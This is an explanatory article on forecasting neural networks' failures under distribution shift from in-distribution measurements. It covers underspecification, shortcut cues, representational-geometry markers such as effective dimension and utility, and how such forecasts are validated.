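# Predicting deployment failure of neural networks from representation-level measurements

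## Why high test accuracy does not rule out failure in deployment

Researchers try to predict deployment failure by looking inside trained neural networks for signs that they will do badly on data unlike their training data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on examples with known answers, adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly match those answers. They then test it on examples they kept out of training. The fraction it gets right is its test accuracy, the usual reason for trusting a network with real work.

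The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so both are in-distribution (ID) data. A high test score is good evidence about performance on more data from that source, but deployed models tend to receive data from other sources, such as X-rays from another hospital. Data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and the change from ID to OOD data is a distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits deployment error into the error on the training distribution, which is all an ordinary test set measures, and the additional error from moving to a new distribution.

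The size of the drop in performance on outside data varies a great deal. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, found a drop in all of them. One network still detected about 85% of true cases in a new group of older trauma patients, but the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. Another network's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. A buyer could hardly have predicted from the internal figures alone which network would do worse on outside data.

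### Representations and linear probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the list that a layer produces for one input is that layer's representation of the input.

The last layer of an image classifier converts a representation into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the last layer can separate two classes only if a flat boundary fits between them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The layer before it, the penultimate layer, therefore has to produce representations in which the classes are already separated. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, give this as their reason for taking measurements at the penultimate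 layer, and most work on image classifiers also takes measurements there.

A linear probe applies the same kind of readout at any layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it, and record each input's representation *h* at the chosen layer. They then train a new classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to predict the label from *h*, adjusting only *W* and *b*. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The probe's accuracy on new data measures how well flat boundaries separate the labels at that layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

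A probe's labels can differ from the ones the network was trained on. Researchers can train a probe on new classes, to see how useful the representation is for another task, or on a side fact, such as which hospital took an X-ray. Probes for side facts are easy to misinterpret. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that this does not by itself show that the model relies on it. In Alain and Bengio's experiments, probes on an untrained network with random weights cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so the digit information was available in usable form even though the network had not been trained to use it.

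### Underspecification

Many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out in-distribution data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determine which predictor it returns.

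Their simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and *D* fit the counts equally well. Some of these pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

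Image classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy can also differ much more on corrupted images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard deviation was smaller for other corruptions, such as changed brightness (0.3 points). ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together across very different models, but the differences in ID accuracy among these copies were about what chance alone produces, so picking the copy with the best test accuracy would not have helped.

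The same work includes a medical example that is closer to deployment. Ten networks for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, differed only in their random initialisation for the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those images does not fully explain the extra variation. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

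Seed variation also makes comparisons between methods less reliable. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated medical-imaging comparisons in which retraining alone changes the score by about one point. A one-point advantage was likely to be spurious regardless of test set size, and a claim of superiority was safe only if the advantage exceeded three points. Their estimate of seed variation comes from datasets of a few hundred cases, so it may be too high for larger datasets.

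D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the ID data, so the most accurate predictor had to use it, and retraining with another seed would not be expected to fix the problem. Under underspecification, some of the equally accurate networks may be sound and others not. Forecasting failures by measuring networks is more promising in this case, because the sound and unsound networks differ.

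### Four kinds of shift

Pixelating the photographs corrupts the inputs but doesn't change their classes. A pixelated dog is still a dog, so researchers can score the network's own answers and compare them directly with its answers on clean images.

A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, has no output for the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100, so its own accuracy on them cannot be measured. Chou and colleagues therefore freeze the network, train a linear probe on labelled images of the new classes, and take the probe's test accuracy as the network's out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. A low score means that the representation is poorly suited to the new task, but the network may still classify the original ten classes correctly. Predicting which networks will transfer well to new classes therefore addresses only one kind of deployment failure, and a method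 that does this well may not predict other kinds. On corrupted images, for example, Chou and colleagues found that plain test accuracy predicted performance better than their geometric measurements did.

A third kind of shift occurs when a misleading cue stops predicting the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other. On new images from the same two systems, the network reached an AUROC of 0.931. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. At a third hospital system, the network reached 0.815. Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone gives 0.861. Within each of the two original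 systems, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same network reached only 0.805 and 0.733. Much of its performance on the pooled images evidently came from telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do with more than 99.9% accuracy.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, deliberately produced this failure. They trained classifiers on the representations of six pathology foundation models (large networks trained on tissue images for reuse in many tasks). They made diagnosis increasingly correlated with hospital in the training sets but kept the two uncorrelated in the test set. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation grew. The two models whose representations grouped most strongly by hospital, KAIKO and H-Optimus-1, also had the lowest average scores, about 67 compared with 85 for the best model with the same classifier. Strong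 grouping by hospital looks like a warning sign, though six models is a small sample and the score combines robustness with accuracy. Removing the hospital differences from the representations with a standard statistical correction lowered the score in 34 of 48 cases.

Testing on outside data exposes a network's reliance on a misleading cue only if the cue varies between the places tested. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. The networks had relied partly on the printed markers that label left and right, and swapping these markers between images shifted the predictions. They had also relied on how patients were positioned, and because that cue also held in the outside data, it could inflate the score there.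 *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a proxy agrees with the true feature in every population available for testing. A model that uses the proxy then makes the same predictions on all of that data as a model that uses the true feature.

The fourth kind arises when the training data fit two rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. A network could therefore score perfectly by checking either one. The string ")(" has equal numbers but is not properly nested, so a network's answer to it shows which rule the network follows. Using the ink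 or the hospital gave a network extra accuracy on ID data, but here neither rule is more accurate than the other on ID data, so this is a very pure case of underspecification.

No measurement on ID data can predict failure under every shift. This follows from a short proof by Zhao. Suppose some inputs occur in deployment but never in training. Two deployments can then both agree with the training data but have opposite correct answers on those inputs, so no method that learns from the training data alone can do well in both. The same argument applies to forecasts of failure. Any number computed from the network and its ID data is the same for both deployments, even though the network's answers on those inputs are right in one and wrong in the other. Every such forecast therefore depends on an assumption about which shifts will occur.

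### What a forecaster may see and what it forecasts

Forecasting tasks differ first in the data available. Sometimes there are only in-distribution (ID) data, because deployment has not begun. In other cases there are unlabelled deployment data, such as a month of X-rays from a new scanner, without diagnoses. Sometimes a system must assess whether its answer to each input is reliable as the input arrives. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies this last kind of task. It tests how well probes that assess a language model's answers from its activations work when the data or the task changes.

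The thing forecast differs as well:

| Available to the forecaster | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID data only | A ranking of models | Which of two published versions of a network will transfer better to new classes (Chou and colleagues) |
| ID data only | A rule | Whether a network will count brackets or check their nesting (Li and colleagues) |
| Unlabelled deployment data | An accuracy | What share of the new scanner's X-rays the network will classify correctly |
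| One incoming input | The correctness of one answer | Whether a language model's reply to this question is right |

Succeeding at one of these tasks does little to solve the others. Correctly ranking two networks doesn't show whether the better one will be right 90% of the time or 60%. An accurate estimate of 90% doesn't identify which answers will be wrong. Even when we can predict the rule a network will follow, somebody still has to judge whether it is the rule they wanted.

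### System-level measurements and circuit explanations

Chou and colleagues use the word marker for a single number, computed from a trained network and ID data, that is meant to forecast OOD performance. The analogy is to medical markers such as cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body handles fats. A circuit explanation instead identifies a set of components inside the network that together carry out some computation. Researchers test it by ablation, which means disabling a component and watching what changes. Such an explanation could show why a network will fail and where to repair it, which a marker can't do. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability research to provide this information, but they argue that current causal explanations often fail under distribution shift.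 They imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that triggers the masculine article might respond to doctors or to men, and no example from the training distribution can show which, although predicting how the model will translate a sentence about a female doctor depends on the answer.

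## What the measures calculate

Chou and colleagues compare 18 markers, ranging from test accuracy to quantities from statistical physics. All except the accuracy and confidence measures start from the *N* activations of the trained network's penultimate layer, recorded for each of *M* ID images. The activation of unit *j* for image *i* is *z*ᵢⱼ, and the number of classes is *P*.

### Sparsity and covariance

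Activation sparsity is the simplest of these markers:

sparsity = (number of activations with |*z*ᵢⱼ| > 10⁻⁶) / (*M* × *N*)

Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a unit is often silent, meaning it outputs zero, for a given image. The name "sparsity" is misleading because Chou and colleagues' formula counts active units, although they write that higher sparsity means more silent ones. If their code follows the formula, a positive correlation between "sparsity" and OOD performance means that networks with more active units did better.

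Covariance size is the average of |Cov(*j*, *k*)| over all pairs of different units. It goes up when units rise and fall together or when one unit reliably falls as another rises. Doubling every activation multiplies it by four, even though a linear classifier could undo the doubling by halving its weights. Two networks can therefore differ on this marker because of activation scale, which has nothing to do with how useful their representations are.

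### Participation ratio and numerical rank

The next two markers describe the shape of an object manifold, the cloud formed by a network's representations of all inputs in one class. Both start from the covariance matrix of those representations. The matrix's eigenvalues λ are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes, so a long thin cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

The participation ratio (PR) is

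PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. They sum to 6 and their squares sum to 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. If the eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2, the sum is still 6, but the squares sum to 12 and the ratio is 3. Both clouds extend along three axes, but most of the first cloud's variance lies along one of them. The ratio goes up when the variance is spread more evenly over more axes. It doesn't change when the whole cloud grows or shrinks. Chou and colleagues average the ratio over the classes.

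Numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues that are at least one-thousandth of the largest:

rank = number of *i* with λᵢ ≥ 0.001 × λ₁

Both of the clouds above have rank 3. The two measures can give very different values when there are many small eigenvalues. A cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1 has a numerical rank of 100 but a participation ratio of only about 3.9. Numerical rank can also fall when the largest eigenvalue alone grows, because the cut-off rises with it. Chou and colleagues took numerical rank from earlier work on the "tunnel effect", which found that layers with low rank often gave poor linear-probe accuracy on OOD data. That work mostly compared the layers of one network, whereas Chou and colleagues compare different networks.

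The participation ratio and numerical rank of a class's cloud don't depend on where the other classes are. Moving the cloud for cats onto the cloud for dogs, so that no boundary can separate them, would leave both measures unchanged for each cloud.

### The neural-collapse score

Neural collapse is the shrinking of each class's representations towards a single point late in training. The score NC1 measures it by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them:

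NC1 = trace(C_within · C_between†) / *P*

C_within is the covariance of representations around their class means, and C_between is the covariance of the class means. The † stands for a pseudo-inverse, which works like an inverse but leaves out directions in which the class means hardly differ. (Chou and colleagues leave out directions with less than a thousandth of the largest between-class variance.) The formula divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each remaining direction and adds up the results.

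If two equally common classes have means at −3 and +3 on one axis, and a variance of 1 within each class, the between-class variance is 9 and NC1 is ½ × 1/9, or about 0.06. Moving the means to −1.5 and +1.5 raises NC1 to about 0.22. Increasing the variance within each class would also raise it, so a *low* NC1 means strong collapse.

Unlike the participation ratio, NC1 depends on the distance between classes, but it only counts within-class variation in the directions in which the class means differ. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten class means can differ in at most nine directions, while the penultimate layer often has several hundred units. Variation in all the other directions has no effect on NC1, though a linear probe for new classes might well use it.

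### Random projection and the critical number of neurons

GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) measures the properties of these clouds that affect how easily a flat boundary can separate them. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) develops the framework mainly for brain recordings. GLUE represents each object manifold by its convex hull, which contains the class's points and everything between them. This doesn't affect separability, because if all the points of a class lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does everything between them.

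Just checking whether two classes are separable isn't very informative. With 50 images from each class, there are only 100 points in a space that may have 512 or 2,048 dimensions, and in that much room a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 points under any labelling. GLUE makes the task harder:

1. Choose a random subspace with fewer dimensions, *N*′, and project all the points onto it.
2. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the classes.
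3. Repeat with other random subspaces, to estimate the probability of success for that *N*′.

The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest *N*′ for which this probability is at least one half. Compact, well-separated clouds stay separable in fewer dimensions than tangled ones, so a low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate.

In the extreme case, each of two classes is a single point, and the two points lie in unrelated directions from the origin. When projected onto a random line, they land on opposite sides of the origin half the time, so N_crit is 1. Many papers instead report the capacity, α = *P*/N_crit, which is 2 in this case. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives 2 as the largest possible capacity when classes get random labels, reached when every class is a single point. A capacity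 of 0.25 would mean that distinguishing 8 classes takes about 32 neurons.

### Anchor points and support vector machines

Estimating N_crit by repeated projection is slow, so Chou, Kim and colleagues derived a formula for it. Draw a random weight vector **t**, with each coordinate from a standard normal distribution. As a classifier it is usually useless. Now find the nearest weight vector **v** that puts every point on the correct side. N_crit is the average squared distance between **t** and **v** over many random draws:

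N_crit = E[ min ‖**v** − **t**‖² ], where **v** must classify every point correctly

This is related to projection because a boundary in the projected space is also a boundary in the full space, with a weight vector that lies in the chosen subspace. So the classes stay separable exactly when the random subspace contains a weight vector that works. If many weight vectors work, even a small subspace will probably contain one, and a random **t** will also tend to be close to one. In the example with two single points, **t** is on the wrong side of each point half of the time, and each point adds ½ to the average squared distance, so the total is 1, as before. Chou, Kim and colleagues also checked the formula against simulated projections on seven neuroscience datasets. It matched closely, whereas earlier formulas, which assumed random labels and simple correlations between classes, were often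 inaccurate.

Finding **v** is a standard optimisation problem, a quadratic programme, and its solution also gives a weight to every data point. The weight is zero unless the point lies on the final boundary and prevents **v** from being any closer to **t**. Averaging a class's points with these weights gives the class's anchor point for that **t**. A different **t** gives different anchor points, so drawing **t** a few hundred times (Chou, Kim and colleagues use 200) produces a distribution of them. The distribution is concentrated on the parts of each cloud that hinder separation, and points deep inside a cloud contribute little.

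Anchor points play the same role in GLUE as support vectors do in a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding flat boundaries. An SVM uses all *N* dimensions and picks the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest points. Those points are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. GLUE has a new set of anchor points for every random starting vector. An SVM gives the best boundary for a classifier that can use every unit, while GLUE measures how easy separation is on average across random subspaces. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (Hu, Temiz and colleagues, 2024) describes capacity as a measure of how suitable representations are for learning a classification, which is different from the performance of an optimal decoder.

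Papers differ on what to call this contrast. Chou and colleagues describe the SVM as the best case, while *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes its margin as the worst case. Both descriptions are defensible because the SVM finds the best boundary, but the worst-placed points, those closest to the boundary, set the width of its margin.

### Effective dimension, radius and utility

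N_crit is a single number, and clouds of quite different shapes can share it. To break it down, Chou, Kim and colleagues split each anchor point **s** into two parts. The centre **s**₀ is the class's average anchor point over all draws. The deviation **s**₁ = **s** − **s**₀ is what remains, and it reflects variation within the class. For each draw, they then calculate three quantities. With several classes these need matrices, but for a single class they are simply:

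- *a* = (**s**·**t**)² / ‖**s**‖², the squared length of **t** when projected onto the anchor point;
- *b* = (**s**₁·**t**)² / ‖**s**₁‖², the same for the deviation alone;
- *c* = (**s**₁·**t**)² / (‖**s**₀‖² + ‖**s**₁‖²), which has the numerator of *b* but also has the centre in its denominator.

Writing E for the average over draws, effective dimension *D*, effective radius *R* and effective utility *U* are

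*D* = E[*b*] / *P*

*R* = √( E[*c*] / E[*b* − *c*] )

*U* = E[*c*] / E[*a*]

The definition of *D* relies on the fact that if a random vector **t** has a variance of 1 in every direction, its projection onto a *k*-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of *k*. For a spherical cloud, *D* therefore equals the dimension of the sphere, and *R* reduces to ‖**s**₁‖/‖**s**₀‖, the size of the cloud relative to its distance from the origin. *R* increases when a cloud widens or its centre moves towards the origin.

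*D* and *R* also depend on how the classes lie relative to each other. In tests on artificial clouds, Chou, Kim and colleagues found that *R* rose when the two centres pointed in similar directions, and *D* fell when the two clouds stretched along similar directions. A low *D* can therefore mean that each class varies in few directions, or that the classes vary in the same directions. Sharing directions helps separation because one boundary can then run parallel to both clouds. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists stronger alignment between the directions in which the classes vary among the things that make separation harder. This is apparently a slip, since the paper draws on the same framework and the same kind of artificial clouds.

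The three definitions fit together. Since 1 + *R*⁻² equals E[*b*]/E[*c*], and E[*a*] equals N_crit,

N_crit = *P*·*D* / (*U*·(1 + *R*⁻²))

We can check this by starting with *P*·*D*, which equals E[*b*]. Dividing by E[*b*]/E[*c*] leaves E[*c*], and dividing that by *U* leaves E[*a*]. The identity is true by construction for any clouds, so we learn nothing about a network by finding that the identity holds for it.

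The formula is still useful for seeing how each measure affects N_crit. Suppose two classes have *R* = 1 and *U* = 0.9. If *D* is 10, N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or 11.1. Lowering *D* to 6 lowers N_crit to 12/(0.9 × 2), or 6.7. But if *R* also rises to about 2.24, N_crit returns to 11.1.

This kind of trade-off occurs in real networks. Chou, Le and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, from starting weights of differing complexity. By the end of training, the networks all had about the same capacity, but those with simpler starting weights reached it with a smaller *D* and a larger *R*. Comparing N_crit alone would not have shown this difference.

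### What utility measures

Utility, which began as a correction factor, is the hardest of the three measures to interpret. Chou, Kim and colleagues found that an approximation of N_crit from earlier theory, *P*·*D*/(1 + *R*⁻²), was always too low on their data. They defined *U* as the ratio of the approximate value to the exact one, so dividing the approximation by *U* gives the exact value. They left the interpretation of *U* to future work.

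For simple clouds, the definitions do give *U* a meaning. If the clouds are spherical and uncorrelated, and haven't already shrunk almost to points, then approximately

*U* = *D*·*R*² / (1 + *D*·*R*²)

In this formula, *D*·*R*² comes from variation within the classes and the 1 comes from their centres. So *U* is roughly the share of N_crit due to within-class variation. It falls when clouds lose dimensions or get smaller, and approaches 0 as they shrink to points.

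Chou and colleagues describe *U* in words in several places, and the descriptions don't all fit the formula:

| Description of *U* | Does it fit the formula? |
|---|---|
| Collapsing the clouds to points sends it to 0 | Yes |
| A low value means inefficient compression | Broadly. Once clouds are small, most of N_crit comes from the centres, so shrinking the clouds further gains little |
| It quantifies the amount of excessive compression | No, the direction is wrong: more compression gives a lower value |
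| A high value goes with compact, low-dimensional clouds | No, such clouds have a low value |
| Classes are more separable when it is high | Only if *D* and *R* stay the same |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. When clouds shrink to points, *U* goes to 0, but the classes are very easy to separate because *P*·*D*/(1 + *R*⁻²) also goes to 0. The pseudocode for *U* from Chou, Kim and colleagues computes one *minus* the ratio, so following it literally would reverse the direction of the marker.

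The formula for spheres also implies that *D* and *U* are not independent. With *R* = 1, *U* is about 0.91 when *D* is 10 and about 0.86 when *D* is 6. The worked example above held *U* at 0.9 for simplicity; letting it change gives N_crit values of 11 and 7, which are nearly the same. Because the two measures are related, a low *D* and a low *U* in the same network are weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

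*U* also varies much less than *D* in practice. In the published ImageNet networks for which Chou and colleagues list values, *U* ranges from 0.888 to 0.956, which could change N_crit by only about 8%. *D* ranges from 6.5 to 13.1, a factor of two.

### Why a low dimension could be a bad sign

By the identity, a lower *D* makes the classes easier to separate if *R* and *U* stay the same, so most work with GLUE treats a falling *D* as a sign of success. In monkeys looking at pictures of objects, Chou, Kim and colleagues found that *D* and *R* fell, and capacity rose, from the raw image to visual area V4 and from there to the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. In a mouse learning to classify the rate of clicks and flashes, *D* and the mouse's accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 over 22 sessions. Chou, Le and colleagues proved that, for a simple two-layer network after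 one step of training, accuracy on new data from the same source rises with capacity.

Chou and colleagues read the same quantity the other way. They propose that, among networks with similar ID accuracy, a low *D* and a low *U* are warnings of poor performance on new classes. (One sentence on their conference poster has this backwards, but the correlations on the poster agree with the paper.)

These two readings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can make the task easier by giving all cats nearly the same representation. This shrinks differences in coat or face shape and lowers N_crit for cats against dogs. But a linear probe that sorts cats by breed needs those differences, and can use only what remains of them. Chou and colleagues call this overspecialisation. They link it to shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass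 around them, arguing that a network with low *D* and *U* relies on fewer features.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't follow from GLUE. Every term in the identity describes the training classes, so we can't use it to determine whether the extra variation in a high-*D* network would help beyond those classes. Some of that variation could be noise. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 along every axis changes the eigenvalues from (4, 1, 1) to (5, 2, 2) and raises the participation ratio from 2 to about 2.45, but doesn't make the representation more informative. The same objection applies to effective dimension. The link to shortcuts is even weaker, since a network could use the grass and still keep plenty of other variation.

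The earlier findings that Chou and colleagues review are mixed on whether low-dimensional representations help a network generalize. In one study, networks with lower-dimensional representations had better ID test accuracy. Another found that neural collapse can extend to new classes if the network has trained on enough classes with enough examples, so collapse need not be harmful. A third improved OOD performance by encouraging varied, uncorrelated features. Only experiments can settle whether a low *D* is a good or bad sign for a new task.

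### Why the networks need similar ID accuracy

An untrained network has a very high *D* because its random weights spread the images of each class over many directions. Its representations are poor, however, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such networks generalise badly. A higher *D* is therefore not always better, and ranking networks by *D* alone could put an untrained one at the top.

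A network can have a high *D* because it has kept useful variation or because it hasn't yet learned to group images by class. ID accuracy helps distinguish the two cases. If two networks both classify the training classes well, both must have learned much of this grouping, so a difference in *D* is more likely to reflect how much other variation they kept.

Chou, Le and colleagues found that transfer to new classes can improve and then worsen as a network's features change more during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and adjusted a scale factor that controls the amount of change. The features hardly change at low settings (lazy learning), where most of the learning happens in the output layer, and change a lot at high settings (rich learning). They then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose until the scale factor reached around 0.1, and had dropped sharply by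 around 1.0. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images did not follow this drop.

If compression of the training classes increases as learning gets richer, *D* should predict transfer in the direction Chou and colleagues propose only past the peak. Before the peak, a falling *D* would accompany better transfer. Their proposal therefore applies to networks that have already learned the task well. In their experiments, all the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. That seven-point range is fairly wide to call "similar", and some of the networks may be better than others in ways that have little to do with compression.

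A reported "manifold dimension" is also hard to interpret without knowing which classes the clouds come from. Chou, Le and colleagues measured the clouds of the *new* classes, CIFAR-100. In one type of network, VGG-11, the drop in capacity came with a larger *R* and greater overlap between the directions of centres and deviations. In another, ResNet-18, it came with a larger *D*. A high *D* among the new classes was thus a bad sign in ResNet-18, while Chou and colleagues take a high *D* among the *training* classes to be a good one. The two are compatible, since new classes with a high *D* are harder to separate, as the identity implies.

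### Choices in the calculation

Chou and colleagues use 50 points per class and apply GLUE to two classes at a time, so *P* is 2. For the published ImageNet networks, they draw two random classes and 50 representations from each, calculate *D*, *R* and *U*, and repeat this 100 times. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 possible pairs, so 100 draws cover about 0.02% of them. That may well be enough to estimate an average, but most random pairs are of unrelated things, so the average contains little information about how the network represents classes that are easy to confuse, such as two similar breeds of dog.

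Fifty points is also a small sample of a cloud with many dimensions. Chou, Kim and colleagues tested GLUE on artificial clouds of known shape, with 200 points each in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Their estimates of *D* and *R* followed the true values, but with few points *D* tended to be too low for narrow clouds, and *R* too low for clouds of high dimension. The published values of *D* are therefore best used to compare networks measured in the same way, not as literal counts of directions. Even in such comparisons, a network with narrower clouds may get a lower *D* than another although its classes vary in just as many directions.

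Before the calculation, Chou and colleagues apply a transformation called Gaussianization, which comes from earlier work on capacity, to make sure that the two clouds are separable. GLUE requires this because, if no boundary separates two classes in the full space, the probability of separating them may never reach one half in any projection, and N_crit would then be undefined. *D*, *R* and *U* therefore describe the transformed points rather than the raw activations.

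The images can come from the ID test set or the training set. Chou and colleagues found similarly strong correlations with OOD performance for both, so a developer without held-out ID images can calculate the markers from the training data.

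## How a forecast of failure is tested

To test whether a marker such as effective dimension forecasts failure, researchers train or download a collection of networks. They calculate the marker for each network from ID data, measure the network's OOD performance, and usually compare the two with a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if ranking the networks by marker gives the same order as ranking them by performance, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

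A high correlation is easier to get than one might expect. Researchers learned much of what can go wrong by trying to predict ordinary generalization, which is performance on in-distribution (ID) data.

### What researchers can hold out

If the same networks and data serve both to choose a marker and to test it, a good result may show only that the marker fits them. Researchers can keep back several things for the test:

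| Held out | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The result doesn't depend on the particular images | Whether it holds for other networks |
| Random seeds | It holds for retrained copies | Whether it holds for other training settings |
| Training settings | It holds for, say, a new learning rate | Whether it holds for other network designs |
| Architectures | It holds for a new network design | Whether it holds for other shifts |
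| Whole shifts | It holds for a change in the data that had no influence on the marker | Whether it holds for the next shift |

Holding out a random fifth of the networks is a weaker test than it looks. If a researcher trains five copies with each combination of settings, almost every network in the test group has the same settings as a network outside it. A rule that only lists the average accuracy for each combination would then pass, even though such a rule can fail badly on unseen settings, as one did in Li and colleagues' bracket experiments.

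A held-out shift is one that played no part in choosing or fitting the marker. If a researcher picks the marker that best predicts transfer to CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-100 is not held out, even if the researcher trains the test networks afterwards. The same problem arises when choosing between networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to select a network in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020): by accuracy on the training sources, by leaving out one source at a time, and by an "oracle" that uses data from the test source. They concluded that the selection rule has a significant effect on the results and should count as part of any method.

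Large pretrained networks add another difficulty, because pretraining can leak information about the test data (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). The pretraining data may already include examples of a shift that the researcher considers new.

### When a marker only reveals the training settings

Suppose a researcher trains four networks with a low learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) and four with a high one. In this invented example, each cell gives a network's marker and then its OOD accuracy:

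| Learning rate | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4, 50% | 4, 54% | 6, 50% | 6, 54% |
| High | 10, 60% | 10, 64% | 12, 60% | 12, 64% |

The ordinary correlation between the marker and accuracy is 0.88 across all eight networks but exactly zero within each row. At the low learning rate, networks average 52% accuracy whether their marker is 4 or 6. A higher learning rate raises both the marker and the accuracy, so the marker doesn't help predict accuracy once the learning rate is known.

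Such a marker could still help someone who downloads a network without its training details. But it would mislead them if something other than the learning rate had raised it. They also couldn't use it to choose between copies that differ only in their random seed, like D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to predict the generalization gap, which is a network's training accuracy minus its in-distribution (ID) test accuracy. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout (silencing random units during training). Training a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination gave 3⁷, or 2,187, networks, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same training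 loss, because otherwise the loss itself could have predicted the gap.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" tested more than 40 measures, many of them calculated from the weights. It scored each one with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of network pairs the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It also reported a controlled version, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and then averages over the settings. A measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

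Sharpness measures did best overall. They express how small a change to the weights can spoil the network's training accuracy. One version reached a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516. A measure from a well-known theoretical bound, based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, had a τ of −0.537, so it ranked networks in roughly the opposite order to what the theory suggests.

Ψ does not fully solve the problem in the invented example, because one setting still differs within every comparison and a measure may only track that setting. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues ranked the values of each setting by conventional wisdom, such as a higher learning rate being better. The seven resulting correlations average 0.59. A score that added up these rankings, without measuring the network, would therefore beat the sharpness measure's 0.516. Most of its advantage would come from dropout, where the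 conventional ranking scores 0.97 and sharpness scores 0.15.

The study also tested how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same sharpness measure scored 0.054, compared with 0.050 for the true gap with random errors of about five percentage points added. Fixing all seven settings at once was impossible because it left no networks to compare. That test would need networks trained from several seeds for each combination of settings.

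### Good averages can hide reliable failures

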